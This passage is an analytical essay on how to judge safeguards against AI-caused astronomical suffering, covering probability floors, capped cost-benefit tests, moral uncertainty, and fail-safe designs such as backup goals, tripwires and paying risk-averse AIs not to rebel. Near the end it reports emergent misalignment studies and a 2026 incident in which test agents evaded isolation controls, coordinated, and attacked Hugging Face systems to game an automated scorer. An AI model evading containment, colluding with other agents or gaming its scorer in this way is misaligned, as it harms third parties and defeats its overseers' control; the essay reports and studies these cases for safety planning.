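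*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* contains a much narrower set of guesses. This forum discussion concerns a coding error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of a language model's reward. Kokotajlo said he would have put the chance of a catastrophe from such an error at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. He lowered this to about 1 in 30,000 after another participant argued that developers would notice and switch the system off. That participant gave a chance of less than one in a million, but his estimate was for extinction rather than suffering. He was considering a scenario in which an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of its goal kills everyone before anybody notices.

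He said he didn't go lower because very small probabilities are strange, and he doubted that he could make a million statements of the same type and be wrong about only one. For the same reason, he would assign a one-in-a-million probability to a mugger's claim to be God, and he still wouldn't pay the mugger. His estimate therefore reflects the limits of his own precision as much as any evidence about AI. Kokotajlo agreed that nobody should act on a probability that exists only because smaller ones feel uncomfortable, but said he had concrete reasons for his own estimate, including that the error had already happened once at a major company.

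Saeri and colleagues conducted the most systematic survey, although it concerns ordinary catastrophes rather than the worst outcomes. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over three rounds, letting the experts see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before.

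| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik (2011, last updated 2019) | About 70% | Space colonisation increases total suffering, if it happens |
| Kokotajlo, in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* (2019 or later) | About 1 in 30,000 | Catastrophe worse than death from a reversed goal |
| Another participant in the same discussion | Under 1 in a million | An AI with a reversed goal kills everyone unnoticed |
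| Saeri and colleagues (2026) | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, by 2030 |

None of these figures is the probability of an s-risk as a whole. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. Their scale for rating harm had no category for harm to AI systems, which would account for most of the suffering in many s-risk scenarios. They asked about the welfare of AI systems, but the experts found it hard to apply the scale to AI.

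Better methods could help somewhat. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* recommends wider use of structured expert surveys like this one, and finds that people who study existential risk often rely on poorly produced figures even when sounder ones exist. But surveys can't replace missing observations. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that orbital data bring all reasonable estimates of asteroid risk close together. No comparable data exist yet for digital minds or the goals of future AI systems.

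### Signs of a poor estimate

Anyone judging a proposal will probably meet a number that its supporters produced themselves. Several features should lower confidence in it.

- The figure lies just above the probability floor, and its author can't explain why it isn't ten times lower.
- The author has lent the probability of a broad category to a narrow scenario. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, but a $100 billion loss would qualify, so the figure says almost nothing about an AI that keeps people in misery.
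- It's unclear what the number covers. Aird, who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, last updated in May 2023, warns that it is often hard to tell exactly what is being estimated and under which assumptions.
- The author counts several similar estimates as independent support. Aird notes that many estimators had probably seen each other's figures.
- A total treats overlapping risks as separate. Eighteen independent risks at 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the experts' categories overlap, since an AI that helps somebody build a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.
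- There is no range. Kokotajlo's factor of ten in either direction is more informative than a single precise figure would have been.

An estimate with one of these faults may still be roughly right, but anyone judging the measure should check whether it would still be justified if the probability were a hundred times smaller.

### Judging a measure by ordinary failures

We can judge some measures without estimating the probability of an s-risk, because many of the failures that could lead to astronomical suffering are much more likely to do ordinary damage. People install sprinklers because buildings catch fire, without first estimating the chance that a fire will destroy the whole city, although sprinklers would help prevent that too.

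The calculation extends the simple test of whether p × r × H exceeds the cost C. As before, p is the probability of the failure and r is the share of it that the measure removes. Let H₀ be the ordinary harm the failure does, q the chance that it becomes astronomical, and H₁ the additional harm if it does. The benefit is then

p × r × (H₀ + q × H₁).

Astronomical suffering can only add to the harm, so q × H₁ is never negative. Leaving that term out gives a minimum benefit of p × r × H₀. If that minimum exceeds the cost, and p × r is above the floor, the measure is justified whatever the value of q. So a critic who puts q at one in a trillion and an advocate who puts it at one in a hundred can both support the measure.

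Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that a certain kind of error will cost it $500 million over the next five years, and a check would halve that chance. The check would lower the probability by one percentage point, far above a one-in-a-million floor, for an expected saving of $5 million. If the check costs $1 million, it is worth buying even if the company ignores s-risks. If it costs $20 million, ordinary losses alone don't justify it, and its supporters would have to show that reducing other harms is worth the remaining $15 million.

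This reasoning holds only if the measure reduces the ordinary failure, p refers only to failures the measure can stop, and the measure does not increase q. A change that prevents many small failures but makes the remaining ones more likely to become astronomical could do harm overall. Some measures, such as a safeguard that operates only after an AI has escaped all human control, prevent no ordinary losses before the extreme case occurs, so their supporters still have to estimate how likely that case is.

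## Counting the benefits under ordinary moral views

How much a government or a donor should pay for a measure depends on both how much it lowers the risk and how bad the harm, H, would be. Whoever judges the measure has to value H in a way that people with ordinary moral views can accept.

### Five common views

In one possible future, an AI takes control, keeps many of the people now alive in misery, and later creates far more minds that also suffer. People with quite different moral views have reasons to prevent this, but they don't all count the same victims.

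Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to support measures against the worst AI outcomes, since they and everyone they know could be among the victims. This reason gets stronger with the number of living victims, up to about 8 billion. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes that kill, even if future generations don't matter at all.

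Duties not to cause grave harm apply most directly to whoever builds or deploys the system. They apply more directly to a company whose own product might torment people than to a donor who could have helped to stop it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to which the victims have not consented. They claim only that this duty explains many people's intuitions, not that we have it. The duty is limited to significant risks because a duty to avoid every such risk would forbid driving past a pedestrian. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs something like a probability floor.

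A third view adds up everyone's welfare but limits how good or bad any outcome can be. Future people, animals and digital minds can all count, but each extra victim makes things worse by less than the one before. Bradley Monton objects to such limits in a passage that Baker endorses in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024). Monton says that we can always imagine a decision helping more orphans, and that each additional orphan's well-being matters as much as that of the orphans already counted. With a limit, a person's agony could hardly matter because so many others are suffering too.

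People who give priority to the worst off think a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Victims of extreme suffering would be worse off than almost anyone, so this view raises H, though normally by a finite factor. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument for the much stronger claim that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering of a certain depth. Anyone who relies on that claim has gone beyond ordinary concern for the worst off and is assuming that suffering outweighs good things.

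Finally, some people see no value in creating happy people. For them, the loss of future happy lives doesn't make extinction bad. Most versions of this view still treat it as bad to create someone miserable, and happy lives elsewhere in the same future don't make up for it. But a person who ignores everyone who doesn't yet exist has a reason to act only if some of the victims are alive now.

### How people weigh suffering against happiness

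*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people judge the value of human populations, including whether they weigh happiness and suffering equally. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the experiments generally found that people give misery somewhat more weight than happiness. The Center concludes that the public's views, on average, imply a priority on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings.

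The asymmetry doesn't appear in every answer. The philosopher William MacAskill reported that participants were just as positive about creating a new happy person as they were negative about creating a new unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* accepts this as a summary of one question but not of the whole study. Both results could be right, since people may judge adding one person differently from an entire population. Shulman and Thornley also cite the study as evidence that people tend to think creating happy people is good, so the last of the five views is probably not the most common.

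A weak asymmetry supports less than the Center's conclusion may suggest. If suffering gets twice the weight of happiness, benefits that came to 60% of a measure's cost now exceed it, but benefits that came to 1% still fall far short. Doubling H also matters little when estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred.

People's answers about unfamiliar futures also depend on how researchers ask the question. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley see this as a sign that arguments about the future can persuade people. The variation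 is also a reason not to base a large budget on the answer to a single question. Ranking one imaginary population above another also doesn't show that a person would pay for the difference.

### Agreement when a measure is free

Advocates often say that virtually all moral views favour reducing s-risks if all else is equal, and this is nearly true. There are exceptions. For example, people who ignore everyone not yet born or built have no reason to prevent suffering that only future digital minds would experience. People who are certain that software can't feel anything would also see no benefit in trying to prevent it. But most people who think such suffering is possible would accept a safeguard that prevented it and had no downsides.

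Two people who would both take a free safeguard may disagree once it costs $100 million. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can prevent a death from malaria for $2,000, so the same money would prevent 50,000 deaths. If one person gives digital minds the same weight as humans and the other gives them a thousandth of that weight, they could easily disagree about whether the safeguard is worth 50,000 lives. Assuming that "all else is equal" also leaves out any delay to a useful product, the time of scarce researchers, and the chance that the safeguard backfires.

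This kind of agreement is most useful for breaking ties. If two designs cost a company the same and work equally well, that is a good enough reason to choose the one with the slightly lower risk of extreme suffering.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

Shulman and Thornley address longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. In one prominent argument, longtermists claim that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots" because it would require governments to impose extreme burdens on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. An argument based on astronomical suffering has the same problem.

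Their alternative is the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. An agency estimates what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million for 2021.

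Shulman and Thornley apply the method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they derive a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined. They propose a set of measures, including vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect these to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. The calculation is then

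181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

The costs come first and the benefits may come ten years later, so the benefits are discounted at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The measures therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if it counts only the benefits to those Americans.

The weakest input is the assumption that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that, for all we know, could be ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement, although they consider it a low bar and think 0.5 percentage points more likely. If we count only living Americans and keep Shulman and Thornley's other cautious assumptions, the case fails if the true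 reduction is below about 0.08 percentage points.

Some of the measures don't need this estimate. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the United States could justify spending up to $32 billion a year to lower the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by 0.2 percentage points, because COVID-19 cost the country an estimated $16 trillion. The pandemic measures on their list cost less than that. A safeguard can be justified in the same way, by the ordinary failures it prevents.

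The argument's method applies to s-risks, because people can put a limited value on preventing a catastrophe without settling how much the far future matters. The argument itself doesn't transfer directly, because it concerns deaths, and at most $10 billion of the total cost is for AI safety and governance.

### The capped test

The capped benefit of a measure is what it is worth when only harm to people alive today counts. Let d be the difference made, N the number of living people the measure would protect if the failure occurred, v the money value of protecting one of them, and c the cost. The capped benefit is d × N × v, so the measure breaks even when

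d = c / (N × v).

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million, the failure would harm all 8 billion people alive, and the judge values each life at $1 million. Then

d = $100 million / (8 billion × $1 million) = 0.0000000125,

which is 1.25 in 100 million, or 1 in 80 million. This is far below a floor of one in a million. A safeguard that made exactly this difference would pay for itself on the capped calculation, but a judge who uses the floor would give it no weight. If the safeguard lowers the risk by one in a million, the same values support spending up to

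0.000001 × 8 billion × $1 million = $8 billion.

A measure therefore has to pass both tests. The floor excludes measures that make a tiny difference and would look worthwhile only because the stakes are so large. The capped calculation excludes measures that make a large enough difference but cost too much.

The cap alone would protect the judge from Pascal's mugger, because at Pascal's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, even saving everyone alive is worth only 80 cents. But the cap would still justify spending millions on a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them, so the judge also needs the floor.

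How much to spend on saving a life depends partly on who is paying. A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $2,000 shouldn't pay $1 million to save one through AI safety. A national government may count only the lives of its own citizens.

| Who is judging | People counted | Value per life | Break-even difference for $100 million | Most they should pay for a one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
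| Donor with Wilkinson's malaria option | 8 billion | $2,000 | 1 in 160,000 | $16 million |
| Judge in the worked example | 8 billion | $1 million | 1 in 80 million | $8 billion |
| US government, lowest official value | 330 million | $7 million | 1 in 23 million | $2.3 billion |

For the donor, a $100 million safeguard has to lower the risk by more than six in a million to do as much good as malaria prevention, so passing the floor isn't enough. The US government would break even on a safeguard at that price with a much smaller reduction, so the floor is the stricter test for the government.

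N should include only people the failure would harm. If it would harm a million people instead of 8 billion, the break-even difference in the worked example rises to 1 in 10,000. If the failure is distant, many people alive now will die before it happens, and discounting reduces the benefit further. At 7% a year, a benefit 50 years away is worth about a thirtieth of the same benefit today.

How much a measure lowers the risk also depends on what other safeguards exist. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the overall risk is 1%. One measure would halve the first chance and another would halve the second. Either alone lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but whichever is added second lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

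The official values are for preventing deaths, and preventing a fate worse than death could reasonably be worth more. There is some precedent for this. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for cancer risks than for accident risks, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. A judge might count lasting torment as ten times as bad as death, which would raise the $8 billion to $80 billion. But limiting the number of victims doesn't by itself limit the harm, since an AI might keep a person alive and in pain for a million years. So the multiple has to be finite, and the judge should state it.

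### Victims the cap excludes

The test's largest limitation is that it leaves out future people, animals and digital minds, who are most of the victims in many s-risk scenarios. Suppose an AI kills everyone quickly and then builds trillions of workers that suffer. A safeguard that prevented only the workers' suffering would have no capped benefit, however well it worked, because N would be zero. A safeguard that kept the AI from taking control would get full credit for the lives it saved, although it might do no more to prevent suffering than the first safeguard.

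These victims may still matter even though the capped test leaves them out. If a measure fails the test, its supporters can still argue that the excluded victims count, but they have to say how much.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give some weight to citizens' moral commitments, for instance to animals or future generations, by including what citizens will pay to uphold them. Shulman and Thornley argue that it should, following two legal scholars, Posner and Sunstein. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it assessed rules on access to buildings and counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

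If each of 330 million Americans would pay $5 a year to benefit the long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. The $5 figure is Shulman and Thornley's example, not a survey result. People might pay less to protect digital minds, especially if they doubt that such minds can suffer. But this kind of allowance gives the excluded victims a weight that people have agreed to pay for, and it doesn't grow without limit as the number of imagined victims rises.

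### Aversion to risk

If value is unlimited, giving the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify leads to some very strong conclusions. Some people may favor the extra weight because they think the test isn't cautious enough when outcomes are this bad, and it can sound like ordinary prudence.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known theory of this kind. Suppose a birdwatcher can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 species, but it seems quite reasonable to prefer the sure thing. Buchak's theory allows this preference. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function raises that chance to the power 1.5, an even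 chance has a weight of about 0.35, so the gamble is worth about 35 species, less than the sure 49.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies this degree of caution to humanity's future. In his model, a long happy future would be as good as a long miserable one would be bad, with 10¹⁹ years of life in each. He assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to the happy future, 1 in 10 million to the miserable one, most of the rest to a mediocre future, and 1 in 100 to extinction within a century.

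Since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, expected value favours preventing extinction. But the cautious function lowers the happy future's weight to about 1 in 32 million and raises the miserable future's to about 1 in 7 million, so the miserable future counts nearly five times as much. Hastening extinction makes both futures less likely in the same proportion, so under this theory it ranks above doing nothing, which ranks above preventing extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with longtermists' values or ethics, but is himself agnostic about what we should conclude.

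He also argues that the result may apply to people who aren't cautious themselves. Suppose a climber leading a roped group has to decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. She can't consult the others, but she knows three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should descend, and infers that when our choices could seriously harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Many people in any future population will probably be cautious.

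Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that the duty to avoid significant risks of unconsented harm explains the climber's case more naturally. It also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial procedure on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is. They add that our choices affect which people will exist and how cautious those people will be. In one of their examples, a parent can have a child now, who would face an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The parent can instead wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. If the parent defers to the risk attitude of whichever child will exist, either choice is wrong.

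In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) similarly argues that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when our choices affect who will exist.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical objection to hastening extinction holds even if caution is appropriate. People could instead work directly to prevent what would make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two measures reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a good or middling future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, however cautious one is. Hastening extinction would probably also require violent means, such as wars or reckless AI development, which could make a miserable future more likely. This objection is good and favours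 measures aimed at preventing suffering, although it doesn't settle every conflict between preventing suffering and preventing extinction.

Pettigrew's result depends on premises that the test excludes. It assumes that the future population counts without limit and that full weight goes to a one-in-10-million chance of misery, which no measure could reduce by as much as one in a million. A supporter who defends a safeguard as simple caution should therefore check whether it passes both tests before giving the worst cases extra weight.

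### Averaging over moral theories

An advocate can also reintroduce the strong premises by appealing to moral uncertainty. The argument is that people who doubt that suffering outweighs everything else still can't be certain that it doesn't, and since far more is at stake if it does, perhaps they should act as if it does.

The most prominent theory of moral uncertainty supports this reasoning. On this theory, people should score each option under every moral theory, weight the scores by their confidence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest average. Baker uses the following numbers to show what can go wrong.

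| | Moderate theory (99.999% confidence) | High-stakes theory (0.001% confidence) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | About 10 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 |

The second option wins even though the person is almost certain that the first is better. The imbalance could be much greater with s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings. A judge who is only 0.001% confident that these beings count as much as living people would still have to treat them as 10²⁰ people, more than 10 billion times the number now alive, so the cap would no longer have any practical effect.

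Baker considers several ways to prevent this and finds problems with each. One is to cap the scores. In his example, a function that never exceeds 100 reduces the million to 100, and the first option again scores higher, by about 10 to 5. But a cap can also hide differences that should matter. Suppose one theory, with 49% confidence, puts 100,000 at stake and another, with 51%, puts 10,000 at stake. Both are capped at 100, so the person has to follow the second theory, though the first seems to have the better claim. And someone who is uncertain about morality should probably also be uncertain whether to cap the scores, in which case the high-stakes theory regains its influence.

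Another solution is to rescale the theories so that each one's influence is proportional only to the person's confidence in it. Baker objects that this ignores the stakes. A person equally confident in Peter Singer's demanding ethics of giving and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that recommends taking it easy, would have to give both equal weight.

Other approaches don't take an average. A decision-maker could act on the moral theory they are most confident in. Or they could imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to their confidence in it, and the delegates debate and bargain. A theory with 0.001% confidence would have one delegate in 100,000.

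Someone evaluating an s-risk measure can avoid choosing between these approaches by asking whether the measure is worth its cost under each view they take seriously, without basing the decision on a view they almost certainly reject. They still have reason to consider digital minds when there is a substantial chance that such minds can suffer. Someone who thinks that chance is one in five has an ordinary reason to spend something on protecting them, and can add a stated, limited amount to the capped benefit.

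## Judging designs that limit the damage when alignment partly fails

Fail-safe measures are like airbags, which protect the driver in a crash but don't make a crash less likely. Their value depends on how often control of an AI fails, how often such a failure would lead to extreme suffering, and how often the measure would work in those cases.

Gloor argues that steering away from the worst outcomes is a more modest aim than ordinary AI safety. For a very good outcome, the right people have to build the first dominant AI, describe good values correctly, program them in, and avoid many failures that are hard to foresee. The more modest aim doesn't depend on getting all of this right, so it may require less.

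### How an AI could cause suffering in Gloor's account

Gloor first describes a controlled AI whose builders gave it bad goals. They might wish to punish people outside their group, or care only about humans and ignore animals and digital minds. They might also give every living person a planet or galaxy to rule freely, and some of those rulers would enjoy cruelty. A fail-safe can't help here, because the AI is working as its builders intended. Gloor's remedies are to spread concern for other minds, encourage people with different values to cooperate, and support the AI project with the best values.

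In a near miss, the builders know the risks and try to do well but make a mistake. The AI might care about people in the right way and still reason badly about probabilities or decisions. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI that learns its values from people could give too much weight to values we would now reject. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, and they cared more about preventing these than preventing the pain.

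An uncontrolled AI has goals that nobody intended, and suffering would probably be a by-product of the workers and simulations it uses to reach them, or of fights with other AIs over resources. Gloor infers from this that a more modest goal might lead to more suffering. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up paperclips whenever it uses resources for something else, so it has a reason to keep its simulations small. An AI that only wants to protect one paperclip could devote a whole galaxy to research and defence, because it has almost no other use for it. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume an AI with small ambitions is safe.

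### Gloor's proposals and their difficulties

**Solving the worst near-miss problems first.** Researchers would compare ways of giving an AI its values by how bad the outcome would be if each went wrong, as well as by how likely each is to work. For example, they could ask whether writing down a complete goal is more or less dangerous than having the AI work out what people would want after reflection. This is difficult because they have to predict how systems that don't exist yet would fail. The most specific later idea is Yudkowsky's proposal to keep AI designs far from any that could become catastrophic if their goal were reversed.

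Researchers who only want to prevent the worst outcomes could work on the architectures whose failures would be worst, even if nobody can fully control those architectures. Gloor's main example is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. A capable system that cared only about its reward might take over to protect the source of that reward, and would then resemble the AI with one paperclip. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training leading models, which makes the proposal more relevant. However, developers usually combine it with training on large amounts of human text, so today's models aren't the pure reward-seekers Gloor had in mind.

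These two proposals rest on different guesses. The case for solving near-miss problems first is strongest if a nearly controlled AI could be worse than an uncontrolled one. Gloor's argument for choosing an architecture this way, however, assumes that uncontrolled AI is worse on average. A funder should ask which guess a project depends on.

**Backup goals.** Gloor sees two difficulties with having a simpler goal take over when an AI's main goal fails its safety checks. People with different values have to agree on the checks, and the backup has to take over in the right circumstances. Sotala and Gloor add that if the backup goal were to reduce suffering, a rival AI could create suffering, or threaten to, to control the first AI.

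**Dummy goals** are for developers who test AI systems without expecting them to become dangerous. A dummy goal should be easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress towards general intelligence, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly becomes very powerful. But careless developers, who would benefit most, have the least reason to adopt one.

Baumann developed several of these ideas in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. His version of dummy goals is a benign test environment, which must be complex enough to test an advanced system. It might also avoid tasks that require an AI to model other minds, since that ability is useful for both extortion and cruel simulations. He also suggests tripwires, which offer an AI an apparent chance to gain power, for instance through extortion, and shut it down if it accepts. A very capable AI might recognise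 the trap.

Baumann's most general suggestion is to combine many imperfect safeguards. Suppose four safeguards each miss half of all dangerous cases. If they fail independently, only 1 case in 16 gets past all four. But if an AI that can disable one can disable them all, half of the cases still get through. The result depends on whether the AI has a reason to remove the safeguards, and Baumann says there is no rigorous way yet to ensure that it doesn't. He accepts that many of his ideas, perhaps all, may prove infeasible.

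### Paying risk-averse AIs not to rebel

A more recent proposal, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), would give a misaligned AI something to lose. It recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power matters less to them than the last. Companies would then pay the AIs for their work and let them spend the money on whatever they value, subject to safety checks.

Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, only an offer of more than half the universe would make it cooperate. Forethought instead suggests a utility function with a ceiling,

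u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However much it gains, its utility never exceeds 1. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is therefore worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which is true once x reaches about $394. Spread over time with a 10% annual discount rate, that is about 10 cents a day. Even an AI with one ten-thousandth of this risk aversion would cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day.

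The method has three main limits. No payment works if the AI thinks a successful rebellion is more likely than getting paid, so the method may fail with the most powerful systems. Developers also can't safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over. Forethought reports that caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, in initial experiments on language models with hypothetical stakes. Finally, training for caution could change an AI's character in unintended ways.

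The proposal could also backfire. Forethought points out that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. Pettigrew reached a similar conclusion about cautious longtermists. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, and thinks risk aversion fits better with AIs that follow instructions within limits.

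Risk aversion is also in some tension with Gloor's paperclip argument. An AI that small sums nearly satisfy should be less likely to rebel, but if it took over anyway, it might have plenty of resources to spare for simulations and workers. Gloor accepts that AIs with modest goals may be easier to bargain with, which is what the payments would exploit. Risk aversion reduces suffering overall only if it prevents enough takeovers to make up for any that it makes worse.

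### How often control already fails

Some evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrow task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

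In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, the OpenAI model from the original experiment, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models were generally more susceptible. In five of seven training runs that produced the effect, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill the researchers were trying to teach. They conclude that good training practice can prevent emergent misalignment. However, a developer has to look for the problem to know when to stop training.

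The reported rates also depend heavily on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study found misalignment in about 20% of answers to eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% on a set of 48 questions chosen beforehand. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, explain that the choice of judge and scoring threshold can also change the rate, and that some tests confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. They also list other triggers, including training on incorrect advice and on data that looks harmless. Their benchmark measures eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and hostility towards humans, but not the creation of mass suffering. A model that writes hostile text may also have neither the ability nor a settled plan to act on it.

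A more serious failure happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its AI agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The testing organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

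The agents did this to pass a test. METR found that the attack seemed mainly intended to work out how the automated scorer operated. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but others continued despite recognising that it was outside their task.

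METR's investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools, so some details may change. The incident also can't be used to estimate how often products fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. But blaming the incident on weak security alone would be too optimistic. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls to be enough as agents become more capable.

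These cases show that failures of control are common enough to plan for, but not that such failures lead to mass suffering. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an agent wanted anyone to suffer, and OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model involved.

This difference matters for the calculation. If p is the chance that control fails, q the chance that a failure leads to extreme suffering, and r the share of those cases in which the fail-safe works, the measure makes a difference of p × q × r. Suppose p is 10%, q is 1 in 1,000 and r is 5%. The difference made is then

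0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

This is above a floor of one in a million. If q is instead 1 in 100,000, the difference made falls to 1 in 20 million, well below the floor. The recent evidence is a good reason to raise p, but we learn very little about q from it.

### A cheap proposal and a costly one

Suppose a company runs 10,000 advanced agents and wants to make them risk-averse. Paying each 10 cents a day would cost $365,000 a year. The company pays ten times as much to allow for error, and spends the rest of a $10 million budget on training and tests.

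Suppose another company delays a new model for several months to build a backup goal that takes over if the model escapes, and the delay and engineering cost $2 billion. OpenAI says its response to the July incident involved "significant cost and delays" to its most advanced research, but gives no total.

Every number in this table except the daily payment is invented. The capped benefit is based on $1 million for each of the 8 billion people alive.

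| Question | Risk aversion with small payments | Backup goal after an escape |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the failure? | 1 in 1,000 for a takeover that kills everyone | 1 in 10 for an escape, then 1 in 1,000 for extreme suffering |
| How much of it does the measure remove? | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 |
| Difference made | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Capped benefit | $160 billion | $40 billion if everyone alive would suffer, nothing if only future digital minds would |
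| Cost | $10 million | $2 billion |

The cheap proposal passes easily on these figures. Justifying it doesn't require an estimate of how often a takeover leads to suffering, because preventing the takeover would save the people alive today. Even if it removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would lower the probability by one in a million, which just reaches the floor. Money is therefore a minor concern. The verdict could change if the training backfired. It would do more harm than good if it raised another equally deadly risk by more than 1 in 50,000.

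The case for the costly proposal is much weaker. It passes if everyone alive would otherwise suffer and sparing each person is worth $1 million. But if q is 1 in 100,000, the capped benefit is only $400 million, which is less than the $2 billion cost, and the proposal also fails to meet the floor. If only future digital minds would suffer, its supporters have to justify the cost by the value of those minds.

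The company could strengthen the case by choosing a backup that also helps in ordinary failures. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI doesn't present this as a measure against s-risks, but it resembles a very simple backup goal. If it prevents expensive incidents, the company can count those savings without estimating q.

### False alarms, missed alarms and borrowed evidence

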